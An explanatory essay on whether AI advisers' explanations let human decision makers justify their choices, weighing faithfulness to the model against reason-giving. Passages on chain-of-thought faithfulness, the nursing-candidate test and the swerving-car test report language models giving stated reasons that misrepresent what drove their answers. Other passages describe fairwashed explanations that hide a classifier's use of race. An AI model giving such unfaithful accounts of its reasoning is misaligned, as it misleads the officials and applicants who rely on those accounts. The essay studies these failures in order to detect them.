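# Designing AI explanations so human decision makers can justify their choices to others

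## What it means to justify a decision made with an AI adviser

Officials, doctors and lenders increasingly use a computer's recommendation when they make decisions. A bank officer sees a credit score before granting a loan, and a physician sees a program's reading of an X-ray before choosing a treatment. An AI adviser is a system that recommends, scores or drafts, while a person, the decision maker, makes the decision and answers for it. The decision maker usually owes somebody reasons. This may be the decision subject, whose loan or treatment is at stake, or a reviewer, meaning a court, tribunal, superior or regulator that checks the decision afterwards.

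Many AI advisers give some account of how they reached their output. That account differs from a statement of why a decision is right, so a decision maker who only passes it on will have trouble justifying the decision.

### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes how or why the AI adviser produced its output, while a justification states the facts and rules that make a decision right or permissible. Miller (2017) writes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that a justification tells people why a decision is good and need not describe the process that led to it. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that a legal justification should contain the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and a chain of argument from one to the other. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context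 of discovery (how someone came to a conclusion) and the context of justification (what supports it). He points out that nobody expects a judge to describe how her neurons fired, yet technical explanations of AI often give the equivalent information about a system.

Explanation and justification can each exist without the other. A complete log of a model's arithmetic explains a refusal but may contain nothing that makes the refusal right. A refusal can also be right under the statute, on grounds anyone can check, even when nobody knows why the model recommended it. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, describe a bank that tells a rejected customer only that the algorithm returned a "no". That may well be a reason for the refusal, but it gives the customer about as much insight as a parent's "because I said so". In their view, what counts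 as an explanation depends on what the person asking wants to do with the answer. The answer to "Why is that car red?" is about wavelengths in a physics lesson and about the owner's taste in a chat about his new car. An engineer hunting a bug and an applicant whose claim has failed can ask an AI adviser the same "why", but the engineer's answer may be useless to the applicant.

"Justification" has other meanings in this literature, which causes confusion. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a usage in which a justification explains why anyone should believe a prediction is correct, rather than how the system arrived at it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) use the word more broadly, to ask whether using the model at all is defensible, given its reliability and fairness across everyone it affects. That question matters, but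 answering it doesn't settle an individual case. A model that is right about 95 applicants in 100 is wrong about five, and each of those five needs an answer about their own case.

Legal writers sometimes treat explanation as part of justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) describes an explanation as the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification as that explanation plus the reasons the decision is right and just. This works well enough when the same person decides and explains. With an AI adviser, there are two processes to explain, the model's and the human's, and it is an open question whether an explanation of either belongs in the justification.

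### The caseworker's two explanations

Take an invented case. A statute grants a disability allowance to people who cannot cook or wash unaided on most days. A caseworker has an application on her screen, and the AI adviser recommends refusal with a score of 0.72, where higher scores favour refusal. Beside the score is a breakdown:

| Part of the score | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.30 |
| No hospital visit in a year | +0.21 |
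| Two earlier refusals | +0.13 |
| Postcode | +0.08 |
| Total | 0.72 |

This is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for its share in the model's output. One widely used method, SHAP, starts from the model's average prediction and adds a contribution for each input until the sum equals the prediction for the case at hand:

prediction = average prediction + sum of the contributions

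LMU Munich's teaching slides *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation)* give an example using a model of bike-sharing data. The model's average prediction is 4,515, but for one set of weather conditions it predicts 2,573. SHAP attributes the difference to temperature (−1,654), wind speed (−322) and humidity (+34).

Humidity's 34 is a weighted average of how far the prediction moves when humidity is added to each combination of the other inputs. The prediction rises by 120 when the model has no other input, falls by 27 when it already has temperature, rises by 91 when it already has wind speed, and falls by 50 when it has both. Each change is weighted by how often it occurs across all possible orders of adding the inputs. One small positive number therefore combines two increases and two decreases, which is a reasonable way to summarise a model but far from what most people would understand by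 "humidity raised the forecast".

If the adviser's breakdown comes from a method like this, the base of 0.30 is the average score, and the other numbers show how this applicant differs from the average applicant. Under the statute, the decision depends on whether this man can cook and wash, not on how he compares with the average applicant.

Even if the breakdown describes the model with complete accuracy, it gives the caseworker no lawful reason to refuse. A man who cannot lift a saucepan may never go to a hospital. The earlier refusals may have been mistakes, or his condition may have worsened since. His postcode is irrelevant. A year without a hospital visit is perhaps at least weak evidence of better health, but giving a reason typically means stating a rule or principle broader than the decision itself, as Wasserman Rozen and colleagues note from the work of the legal scholar Frederick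 Schauer. Here the rule would be that people who have not visited a hospital for a year do not qualify, and no legislature has enacted that rule.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that feature contributions do not automatically amount to legal or ethical justification. It separates four things an explanation might do: identify which inputs influenced the outcome, show why the relevant standards are just, tell people how to get the outcome corrected, and name who approved the judgment and who supervises it. The breakdown on the caseworker's screen does only the first.

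Now suppose the adviser also produces a fluent paragraph recommending refusal because a therapist's report records that the applicant cooks alone. This is a much better reason to put in a letter, because it bears directly on the statutory test and the caseworker can check it against the report. It is a lawful reason, but she would still need to establish whether the report describes most days or one good morning, and what the evidence shows about washing, before she had adequate reasons, meaning reasons that meet the standard of the law or the audience to which she owes them.

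The paragraph may not accurately describe how the model produced the score. If the breakdown accounts for the whole score, the therapist's report played no part in it. Text of this kind is often a chain of thought, the written reasoning that a language model produces before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a triangle problem. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres, a model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras' theorem to get 13, and adds the three sides to reach 30. Writing out steps often improves the answer, and the steps look like a record of how the model reached it.

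The steps a model writes out may not show how it reached its answer. If a question includes a false hint that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32, the model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The reader then sees a derivation, although the answer came from the hint. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what made the model give its output. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they led to the result, but not to recount every internal computation. Researchers can test for this, for instance by planting such hints, but a reader of the finished text usually can't.

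So the caseworker has two explanations, one of which may be true, but only the other gives her a lawful reason, and it may be false about the model.

### What moved the model and what moved the caseworker

The caseworker's letter can also be untrue if the reasons she states in it are not the ones that led to her decision.

Two caseworkers might handle the same file differently. The careful one reads the therapist's report first, concludes that the applicant can cook and wash, decides to refuse, and only then looks at the adviser's output. The hurried one has a queue of other files, so she sees the adviser's output of 0.72, accepts the recommendation and pastes in the sentence about the therapist's report. Their letters could be identical, but only the careful caseworker has given her real reasons, the grounds on which she acted at the time of the decision. The hurried one has given reasons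 she found after deciding, which lawyers and researchers call post hoc. She has also rubber-stamped the recommendation, meaning she signed it without forming a view of her own. If the therapist's report records that the applicant cannot cook, this is also overreliance, which means following an AI adviser when it is wrong.

Measuring how faithful the adviser's text is to the model would not distinguish these two caseworkers. The text can be false about the model while the careful caseworker's letter is entirely honest. It can also correctly report that the model relied on the therapist's report, even though the hurried caseworker signed because of the queue. People often use "transparency" to mean both the text's faithfulness and the letter's honesty, and they can easily mistake a test of one for a test of both.

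The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which a person actually acts. For example, a government might have a normative reason to tax sugary drinks, because the tax would reduce child obesity, but its motivating reason might be that several ministers hold stock in a maker of low-sugar alternatives.

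Sincerity does not fully solve this problem. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she was unfaithful, and he would honestly say so if asked, but she was faithful and there was no reason to kill her. Similarly, a benefits officer might misread the therapist's report, sincerely believe that the applicant cooks alone, and refuse the application for that reason. Her letter would state her real reason, but it would be a bad reason. Administrative law determines whether the duty to give reasons requires real reasons, good reasons or both.

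A decision maker can also sincerely give the wrong reasons for her choice. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people who handle email at work to compare pairs of email scenarios and choose the one they would rather have AI help them draft. The effort of writing the email predicted their choices (a correlation of 0.597), but urgency had no measurable overall effect. Asked afterwards what had mattered, the participants ranked urgency first, though only narrowly (an average rank of 2.06, against 2.18 for effort). Urgency also appeared in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing and in 66% of the accounts they gave at the end. Some of that increase is probably an artefact, since the later accounts mentioned nearly three factors each and the earlier ones about one.

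People can miss the influence an AI system has on them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, ran a randomised experiment in which 278 participants rated four products, including a camera and a dog leash, as if buying for a friend. They rated each product three times: after reading its description, after reading either an AI summary of the customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and after reading the other. Participants consistently called the reviews more helpful, yet the AI summaries sometimes moved their ratings more. The summaries had more influence when participants read them first, and a caseworker likewise sees a score at the top of the screen first.

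It is hard to know how much of this carries over to officials. Choosing a dog leash for an imaginary friend involves no statute, case file or possible appeal. "Helpful" is also an imprecise substitute for "influential", since a shopper could find a summary unhelpful and still know that it had swayed her. But the two experiments make it unsafe to assume that the reasons a decision maker reports in good faith are the ones that actually influenced her.

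### Where the question came from

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, credits computer scientist William Swartout's 1983 XPLAIN system as one of the first to separate explaining a recommendation from justifying it with background knowledge. The review also warns that a justification can be meant to win the user over without being genuine, as when a system's makers announce that the best physicians in the country contributed to it. That gives a doctor a motive to adopt the system but no help in judging its recommendations.

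In *CheXplain*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) set out to design a tool that would let physicians explore an AI system's reading of a chest X-ray. They surveyed 38 radiologists and 39 referring physicians, the doctors who send patients for imaging and act on the results. Only a third of the referring physicians expressed trust in an AI radiologist, while 38 of the 39 said they would be likely to trust a human one. The researchers began by looking for explanations of how the system turned an image into a finding, but referring physicians often wanted justification from outside the image, such as the patient's earlier X-rays, how common the disease is, and how similar cases look. The researchers class five of the eight features in the resulting design as justification. They recommend more explanation for radiologists, who analyse the images, and more justification for referring physicians,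 who use the analysis.

In the trial of the prototype, two of the six participants thought the AI had analysed the patient's earlier X-rays. The underlying model reads a single image, and the prototype displayed the earlier ones only so that the physician could compare them. Supporting material placed beside an output can therefore be mistaken for an account of how the system produced it, and a physician who repeated that account to a colleague would unknowingly be saying something false. The study was small, and the paper concedes that questions about AI radiologists were speculative at the time, so it is better evidence that the two needs differ than of how many physicians have each one.

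Ferreira and Monteiro (2021), in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, used CheXplain as their case and considered what happens after the physician has made a decision. Decision makers have to justify themselves to peers, superiors and others, whether or not they used a computer. The two IBM researchers argued that this need should be a central theme of explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making AI outputs understandable. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiment. Its key premise is that to justify a decision influenced by an AI output, a person needs to understand how the system reached that output.

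That step is open to doubt. A physician can often defend a diagnosis from the image, the history and the other tests, without any theory of how the model works. Górski compares this to courts that call expert witnesses. A Polish court is not bound by an expert's opinion. It nearly always follows that opinion, but the judge must still give her own reasons and cannot simply say that an expert has decided. She is not expected to find out how the expert reached the opinion, although she would certainly want to know if the expert had never examined the patient.

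Researchers and lawyers have drawn three different conclusions about how to judge the explanations that AI advisers give:

- Judge them by faithfulness, because, as Barez and colleagues argue, a persuasive account that misreports what drove the output invites trust that the system has not earned.
- Judge them by the reasons they let a person give, because, according to Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*, a human can properly answer for an AI-supported decision only with an explanation of the recommendation, and explanations in terms of reasons suit that purpose best.
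- Do not expect them to supply a person's reasons at all, because, as Wasserman Rozen and colleagues contend, giving reasons serves the law mainly through its effect on the human who has to deliberate and answer for the result, and an explanation generated by a machine has no such effect.

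## The case for judging explanations by faithfulness to the model

A caseworker who relies on the adviser's score needs to know what it is based on. The two earlier refusals may belong to another man with the same name. The postcode may be a proxy for ethnicity, which she may not lawfully consider. The applicant may have a rare condition that hardly appears in the model's training data. She has some chance of noticing these problems if the explanation is a faithful breakdown of the score, but none if it is a fluent paragraph about the therapist's report.

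Her letter will also be wrong if she simply follows the score and then writes that she refused because the applicant cooks alone, since neither she nor the model used the therapist's report. The applicant may spend his whole appeal disputing that report. If he loses, the adviser will count three earlier refusals against his next application instead of two, and he will have had no chance to object to that.

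### What a decision maker needs to know

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) argues that even if only outcomes count, an AI adviser's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the final decisions, because a person makes those decisions after receiving the advice. The paper is responding to some philosophers who think explanations don't matter as long as the adviser is accurate enough. They argue that doctors have long used treatments that work without knowing why, and that AI should not be held to a higher standard.

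He cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with and without help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with it, because they mostly stuck to their first answer when the system disagreed. Professional recruiters, by contrast, relied too much on the system. Those who had an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those who had a 75% accurate one.

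Buijsman argues that explanations should help with both problems because people can use them to check whether a recommendation rests on the right reasons and combines them sensibly. Explanations also help people contest a decision afterwards. An applicant may accept every fact in his file and still object to the office's inferences, but only if he knows what they were. Both uses depend on faithfulness, because people can't learn anything about the model by checking an invented explanation.

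There is little evidence that current explanations do this job, as Buijsman admits. In most studies, feature attributions have made little or no difference to how well people rely on a system. He blames the explanations, because participants who saw them were no better at predicting the system's outputs and so had probably not understood it. A few studies that tailored explanations to make checking easier did reduce overreliance. His reading is fair, but it means his case depends partly on explanations that nobody can yet supply for the most complex models.

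### Faithful and plausible explanations

People can easily mistake a convincing explanation for a faithful one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Developers can get plausibility without faithfulness by training a separate component on human-written explanations. The component learns to produce text that sounds like a good explanation, but nothing in the training ties that text to what the model did.

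Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse here than one that looks like nonsense, because she has no reason to doubt the plausible one.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation don show whether it is faithful to the model. Anyone who could tell by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better user performance doesn't show this either. If a system highlighted random meaningful words when its answer was right and random punctuation when its answer was wrong, users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words. Their decisions would improve, even though the highlights were unrelated to how the system reached its answers.

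Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested misleading explanations on experts in law and criminal justice. They built a bail classifier that used race and gender, then wrote an explanation that matched its outputs but cited only more acceptable factors, such as earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw the misleading explanation than when they saw its actual rules. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes a systematic method for producing such explanations, a practice it calls rationalization. The method needs access only to a model's outputs to generate many simple models that imitate it but look fairer, and a dishonest company can then choose the one it prefers.

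Anyone who judged these explanations by the reasons they offer would have rated them highly, which is probably the best argument for putting faithfulness first.

### Models that people can read directly

One way to avoid misleading explanations is to use models that people can understand without a separate explanation, as Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. In her usage, a black box is a model too complicated for anyone to follow or one that its owner keeps secret. Developers often explain a black box by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and a judge cannot tell whether the case in front of her is one of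 them.

An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still be unfaithful, because it may use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only factors like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. If so, ProPublica's model had the opposite flaw from Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanation, which left out race even though the classifier used it.

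Against COMPAS, with its 130 or more inputs, Rudin sets a model of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The three-rule model predicts no arrest for everyone else, and it is about as accurate as COMPAS. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the three rules would be unlikely to miss such an omission. Clerical errors are also easier to avoid with the three-rule model. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake.

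Rudin suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

This argument is hard to dispute for an adviser that scores applicants from a table of facts, but harder to apply to one that must read a therapist's report, because Rudin's strongest evidence concerns structured data. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) describe a partial substitute in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that cite passages in support of their answers. One component picks out passages, and another answers from those passages alone. Everyone then knows which text the answer rests on, though not why the first component picked it. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable"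 needs testing like any other. Researchers had treated attention weights, which indicate how much a model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

### Testing an explanation against the model

The simplest test is to delete whatever the explanation cites and run the model again. DeYoung and colleagues use two measures, here in words:

comprehensiveness = score on the full input − score without the cited part

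sufficiency = score on the full input − score on the cited part alone

If the model relied on the cited part, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low.

In the caseworker's example, the breakdown attributes 0.21 of the score to the lack of a hospital visit, so removing that item should lower the score from 0.72 to 0.51. Suppose a technician removes it and gets 0.49. The breakdown is off by 0.02, so it is nearly right about this item. The technician then restores the item and removes the therapist's report, and the score stays at 0.72. The adviser's paragraph gave that report as the reason for refusal, but the score did not depend on it, so the paragraph was unfaithful to the model.

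Whether 0.02 matters depends on the use. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough, rather than simply whether it is faithful, since every explanation simplifies the model and so will be wrong somewhere. A gap of 0.02 usually looks harmless, but it can matter near a cutoff. Suppose the adviser recommends refusal at 0.50 or above. The breakdown implies that without the hospital item the score would have been 0.51, still a refusal, when it would actually have been 0.49 and the adviser would have recommended the allowance. The caseworker would want to know that this one item decided the recommendation.

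Researchers cannot always delete an input, so they often change it instead. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an already old language model, to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time, citing skills, character and age. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If age and skills had driven the choice, the model should have still preferred the 26-year-old, who was now a man. Instead, it chose the woman 70% of the time, and none of its explanations in either version mentioned gender.

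The full method repeats this for every concept in a question, such as age, gender or experience. It measures how much changing the concept shifts the model's answers, and how often the model's explanations present that concept as influential. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so a model scores lower if its explanations omit concepts that affected its answers or cite concepts that didn't.

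The same technique can confirm an explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that a language model misread a short piece of code that produces random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. One possible explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. A complete investigation cost about one or two dollars, which an agency could afford for a sample of its cases. Tools that read the model's internal activity did not help an AI predictor predict the effects of such edits, so for now there is no good substitute for running the model again.

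A more demanding test is whether somebody who has read the explanation can predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, show a predictor, itself a language model, one case and the answer that the model under test gave. The predictor then guesses the model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

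gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor gets 80 of 100 cases right without explanations and 85 with them, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. A negative figure means the explanations misled the predictor.

In one failure, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether an imaginary car should swerve. Staying on course would kill four men, and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course and explained that it was following a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

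The test depends heavily on which similar cases are chosen. If they differ from the original in only one respect, the test misses how factors combine. If researchers generate them carelessly, they may make no medical or practical sense. If they differ too much, the predictor needs information about the model that the explanation doesn't give. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea, and the predictor must then guess how it will answer whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation could be faithful and still not help. To avoid these problems, they use real records that differ from the original in at most two features.

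### What the tests miss

A deletion test can mislead when inputs carry the same information. Suppose a family doctor's letter in the same file also records that the applicant cooks alone. If the technician removes the therapist's report, the model gets that fact from the letter and the score stays at 0.72, so the unchanged score would no longer show that the report was irrelevant. *TempShap* (2026), a paper on explaining forecasts, measures this effect with two equally noisy copies of one signal. Deleting them one at a time captures only about half of the pair's contribution, because the model can still use the remaining copy.

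The obvious fix is to delete related items together, but someone has to think of the relation first. This is particularly difficult with unlawful factors, because an agency could delete ethnicity from every file, see no change in any score, and still have a model that uses postcodes as a proxy for ethnicity. The prediction test doesn't rule this out either. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model's every output and still leave out the factors that make the model objectionable.

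A correct attribution can also fail a deletion test. In LMU Munich's bike-sharing example, humidity's contribution was +34, but removing humidity from the full set of inputs raises the forecast by 50 instead of lowering it by 34. Both figures are correct, because the 34 is an average over different combinations of inputs and the deletion test measures only one of them. The caseworker's gap of 0.02 could also arise this way, without any error.

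Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires deciding what the explanation is supposed to mean. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three common measures, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They think the concept of faithfulness doesn't determine what an explanation should mean, and that this has to be decided by how the explanation will be used.

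Their example is a notice that gives a loan applicant two reasons for a refusal. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points of risk, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. A method like SHAP splits the 4 points evenly between the first two factors, so late payments and inquiries score highest and appear in the notice. But if the entry for credit use was wrong, correcting it would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice, and the applicant has no reason to check it.

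Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so the method attributes it to neither. US credit rules do not specify which of these methods to use, but they clearly require some kind of faithfulness, since the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

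These difficulties make it hard to rank explanations of similar faithfulness, but they interfere less with detecting gross failures, which matter most to a caseworker. The nursing explanations, for example, fail whichever measure is used.

### When the true account contains no reason

The main objection to this view is that a faithful explanation may contain nothing a person could offer as a reason. The caseworker's breakdown and Rudin's three rules both have this problem. A judge who followed the rules would have a perfectly faithful explanation for treating a 19-year-old as a risk, that he is 19 and male, but she would be unwise to give it in her judgment. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues more broadly that researchers who prove that explanations are faithful often haven't specified what anyone is meant to do with them, and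 that the proof may not help people use them.

The best reply is that the faithful account helped the caseworker by showing her that the recommendation has no acceptable reason behind it. The recommendation rests on hospital visits, old refusals and a postcode, which is grounds for not following it. She should put the score aside and find out from the file whether the man can cook and wash. If she had seen only the plausible paragraph, she might have signed the refusal.

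This reply is too strong for some decisions. Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* discusses a model that predicts that a patient will die within 24 hours, partly because a priest has visited, which is not a medical reason. Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of medicine, says doctors would still be wrong to ignore the model if it is accurate, because they need to call the family, and the model's track record is enough reason to do that.

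Shah is right about the phone call. The decision to call depends on whether the patient is about to die, and a priest at the bedside is decent evidence of that. If the prediction is wrong, nobody loses an entitlement, whereas a wrongly refused applicant does. The statutory test also depends on the applicant's own abilities, so a good track record with other applicants doesn't justify refusing him. The reply is strongest where a decision maker owes somebody reasons under a fixed test, and weakest where people need only a good prediction.

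Even there, the caseworker still has nothing to put in her letter, although she now knows that she shouldn't rely on the score. If most scores rest on correlations of this kind, she will have to set most of them aside. Buijsman proposes using opaque systems for different tasks. He describes one that suggests which tests to run on a patient who may have sepsis, so that the doctor can explain her diagnosis by the test results. At a health insurer, a model approves straightforward claims, and an employee examines all the others without seeing any AI recommendation. When the insurer rejects a claim, that employee can explain why without mentioning the model.

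## The case for judging explanations by the reasons they let a person give

A caseworker who refuses an allowance has to write to the applicant, who will want to know why. Some philosophers and lawyers therefore judge an AI system's explanation by whether it helps her reach a decision she can defend, in terms that the applicant and a tribunal would recognise as reasons.

Baum and colleagues develop this view in the most detail in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*. Their argument starts with the question of who is to blame when a decision wrongs somebody.

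### Why a person has to decide

Suppose Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects April, a Black woman, for a senior post because of her race and gender. April can blame him and take him to court. Suppose instead that the company hands the selection to a fully automated system, which ranks her last for the same reason. April has suffered the same wrong, but it is hard to say who is to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

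Baum and colleagues give two reasons for closing the gap. A manager who expects blame will take more care. April also deserves someone she can fairly be angry with, who has to admit the wrong and make amends. They compare her with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster that no human contributed to. Neither has anyone to blame, but people built, bought and ran the system that harmed April. They are concerned with moral responsibility and leave aside the kind of legal liability that can make a car's owner pay for a crash that was nobody's fault.

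April might try to blame the developers, or the executives who bought the system. Sometimes she would be right, but the paper lists several cases in which she would not be. So many people may have contributed that nobody can identify one who is responsible. Perhaps none of them could have foreseen the result, since developers often lack the data on protected traits, such as sexual orientation, needed to test for bias. Or the system may be the least biased one anyone could build, with bad results only for rare combinations of traits, in which case its makers have done nothing wrong.

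So the decision should go to a person who sees each recommendation and can reject it. The paper allows exceptions when little is at stake, as with film recommendations, and when there is no time for a person to take over, as with some self-driving cars. The rule applies to hiring, lending and disability benefits.

### What Herbert has to know

Putting Herbert in charge does not by itself make him responsible for wronging April. Under what philosophers call the epistemic condition, people are responsible for doing something only if they are in a position to know that they are doing it. If a woman flips a light switch and a freak fault electrocutes her neighbour, she is responsible for turning on the light but not for the death, because she had no way of knowing it would happen. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but if a trustworthy body has certified the system and nothing on his screen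 suggests bias, he has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her.

An explanation can put Herbert in that position. Suppose it lists April's university, hobbies and postcode as the decisive factors. He may recognise a historically Black university and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and he can then check how the system ranks similar candidates from other universities and neighbourhoods. If he ignores the warning, he is to blame. The paper concedes that this only works if he knows enough to become suspicious.

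A faithful feature attribution would serve that purpose. The case for reasons comes from a harder version of the story, in which Herbert has read the ten best applications himself and put April in his top three. She has excellent grades from Yale, has more relevant experience than most, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, and the system has a good reputation, so either of them could be wrong. The system may be biased against Black women. It may also have detected that applicants with exactly this mix of strengths soon leave for better jobs.

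Herbert cannot tell which it is. If he follows the list, he may be wronging April, and if he overrides it, he may be harming the company. Baum and colleagues conclude that unexplained advice is useless or worse. It changes nothing when Herbert agrees with it or has conclusive reasons of his own. It could improve his decision only when he disagrees and is unsure, but then he cannot tell whether to follow it.

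Contrary to the first half of that dilemma, agreement has some value. Two independent readers who reach the same result give more ground for confidence than one, and Herbert could focus his effort on the candidates on whom they differ. The paper includes an exception to the second half in a footnote. If the system has a much better track record than Herbert, he isn't guessing when he follows it. But track records are hard to establish in hiring, because a company never finds out how the people it rejected would have done.

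The argument also has less force for the caseworker than for Herbert, because her statute sets the test. If the therapist's report and a phone call settle whether the man can cook and wash, she has conclusive reasons and can overrule the score without knowing where it came from. Herbert has a dozen considerations and no rule about how much each should count. A person most needs to know the basis for contrary advice in decisions like his.

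### What an explanation in terms of reasons contains

Colleagues who disagree about a candidate usually settle it by exchanging reasons. They sometimes find that they disagree about a fact. For example, Herbert thinks April has more experience than the other candidates, but the system's data show that she has less. Once he knows this, he can check her CV. It is harder to settle a disagreement when colleagues agree on the facts but not on how those facts should affect the decision.

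In the paper's example, Yale admitted April after her mother bribed the school, and both Herbert and the system have this information. In the system's ranking, the bribe cancels the value of the Yale degree and counts against April as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert, whom the paper describes as "a person of low moral character", agrees that the degree no longer counts. But he likes the bribe because he infers from it that April comes from a rich, well-connected family, which could be good for business.

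A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have reversed the system's output. Herbert might be told that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed the school. Although this is true, he couldn't tell from it whether the bribe only cancelled the degree, which he accepts, or also counted against April, which he disputes. A feature attribution could be just as unhelpful, since it might combine both effects into a single number for the bribe, much as humidity's +34 in the bike-sharing example combined increases and decreases.

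Baum and colleagues therefore want an explanation to list the main facts that counted for and against the recommendation, the facts that strengthened, weakened or cancelled others, and how much each one weighed. Herbert could ask for the lesser factors. They also insist that the explanation give the considerations the system really relied on, and they rule out "confabulations". The fluent paragraph about the therapist's report would fail by their standard too, because the report had no effect on the caseworker's score. So they disagree less with the defenders of faithfulness than it may seem. Both want a true account of the model, but Baum and colleagues also want it in a form that Herbert can weigh against his own reasons.

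The paper is vaguer about how to produce such an account. It suggests building a simpler model that imitates the adviser on cases close to the one at hand, as the existing method LIME does, and taking the reasons from that model. If the imitation shows that a model labelled a picture "wolf" because there was snow in it, that reason is plainly bad. Rudin's objection to imitations applies here in full, because an imitation can match the outputs and still use different inputs. The paper also says that its hiring system is unrealistically simple and that real ones may depend on millions of parameters.

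The paper doesn't dwell on the possibility that Herbert, once he knows how the system treated the bribe, will hire April because her mother pays bribes. By the paper's standard the explanation would have worked, since he would know exactly what he was doing and be fully responsible for it. But he would still have no reason he could decently give the other applicants. An explanation can make a person a fair target for blame without helping her justify anything. The paper is mostly about blame, and only a footnote adds that the explanation would also let Herbert cite the reasons he had when he decided.

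### Putting justification first

Other writers begin with what counts as a good reason. Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, uses the example of a refused loan. A lender may refuse because it expects to lose money, but not because of the applicant's race or because the loan officer used the applications as poker chips and lost. Like the judge's neurons in Górski's comparison, a scan of the officer's brain would be no use to the applicant, because it would show a cause of the decision, which is neither a good reason nor a bad one.

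Hadfield thinks technical explanations give people detail that means nothing to them and fail to connect to the rules for judging the decision. She and her colleagues were exploring a licensing scheme under which an organisation could use a system only if its human managers could adequately justify the system's decisions. It might not matter whether computer scientists would call the system explainable.

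But Hadfield makes an exception to her claim that people don't need to know how a decision came about. She writes that they do need to know when a rule governs how such decisions may be made. Bans on discrimination are such rules. A lender who assures an applicant that race played no part in a decision has to know something about the factors that did play a part.

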